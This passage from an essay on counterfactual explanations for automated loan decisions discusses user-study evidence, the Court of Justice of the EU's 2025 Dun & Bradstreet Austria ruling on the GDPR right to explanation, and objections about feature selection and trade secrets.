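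The result doesn't settle which kind of counterfactual explanation a bank should give. Participants had no way to benefit from a realistic example because nobody knows what aliens normally eat, whereas a loan applicant knows a good deal about what is realistic for her. The test of plausibility was also crude because it allowed only exact training examples, which were often farther from the participant's own choice. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that this distance made the feedback harder to use.

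Evidence on whether counterfactuals help is mixed. In a separate study with the same game, Kuhl and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactuals worked better than no explanation. They contrast this with an experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which people given "what if" explanations did no better than people given none. Lim's participants worked with features called A, B and C, and saw a series of explanations before taking a test. The zookeepers in Kuhl's game could try something, see the result and try again. A refused applicant is in a worse position than either group, because she typically gets one letter and may have to wait years to try again.

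Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. The two groups of zookeepers rated the helpfulness of their feedback at 3.70 and 3.64 on a five-point scale, even though one group had done much better. Ratings may still show whether people find an explanation acceptable, but a bank that wants to know whether its letters help should measure what applicants can do after reading them.

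### What the Court of Justice requires

European law now entitles people to more information about automated decisions than Wachter and colleagues thought it did in 2017. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, a woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

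The Court held that the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" gives her a "genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in her case. Wachter and colleagues had read the phrase as a right to a general overview. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Even if its model is complex, the company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement.

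The Court also accepts something very close to a counterfactual. For profiling like that in CK's case, a national court may, but need not, find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which doesn't bind the Court, similarly says that this "could in particular be appropriate". CDBF, a Swiss banking-law site, calls this a good method and cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

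A single nearest counterfactual may still not give the applicant what the Court requires. "You would have got the loan with 7.5 years in your job" doesn't tell her that the bank also used her income, and the Court wants her to understand which data the bank used. It is safer for the bank to list the data and give several counterfactuals. The bank should also check them on the model that made the decision, because the Court refers to the principles "actually applied", and a counterfactual from a smooth copy of the model might not reflect those. CK's case shows why this check matters, because the information she received contradicted the decision.

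Barocas, Selbst and colleagues objected in 2019 that such explanations give unchecked power to whoever chooses which features to mention. The judgment reduces this power by forbidding the bank to misdescribe its procedure, but the bank can still choose whether to tell the applicant about her income or her years in the job. Barocas and colleagues also see a paradox in the aim of respecting people's autonomy, because the bank would need to know a great deal about the applicant's life to choose the most useful change for her, and she may not want it to.

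Their remaining objection is that useful explanations conflict with keeping the model secret. In the bank's two-feature example, two counterfactuals are enough to reveal the whole rule. If the applicant hears that either 5.5 more years in the job or £22,000 more income would have changed the decision, and she knows the score is linear, she can work out that a year in the job counts as much as £4,000 of income and exactly where the boundary lies. A model with more features would take more counterfactuals, but applicants can gather them by comparing letters.

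Under the Court's ruling, a company can't refuse to explain just because it has a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.
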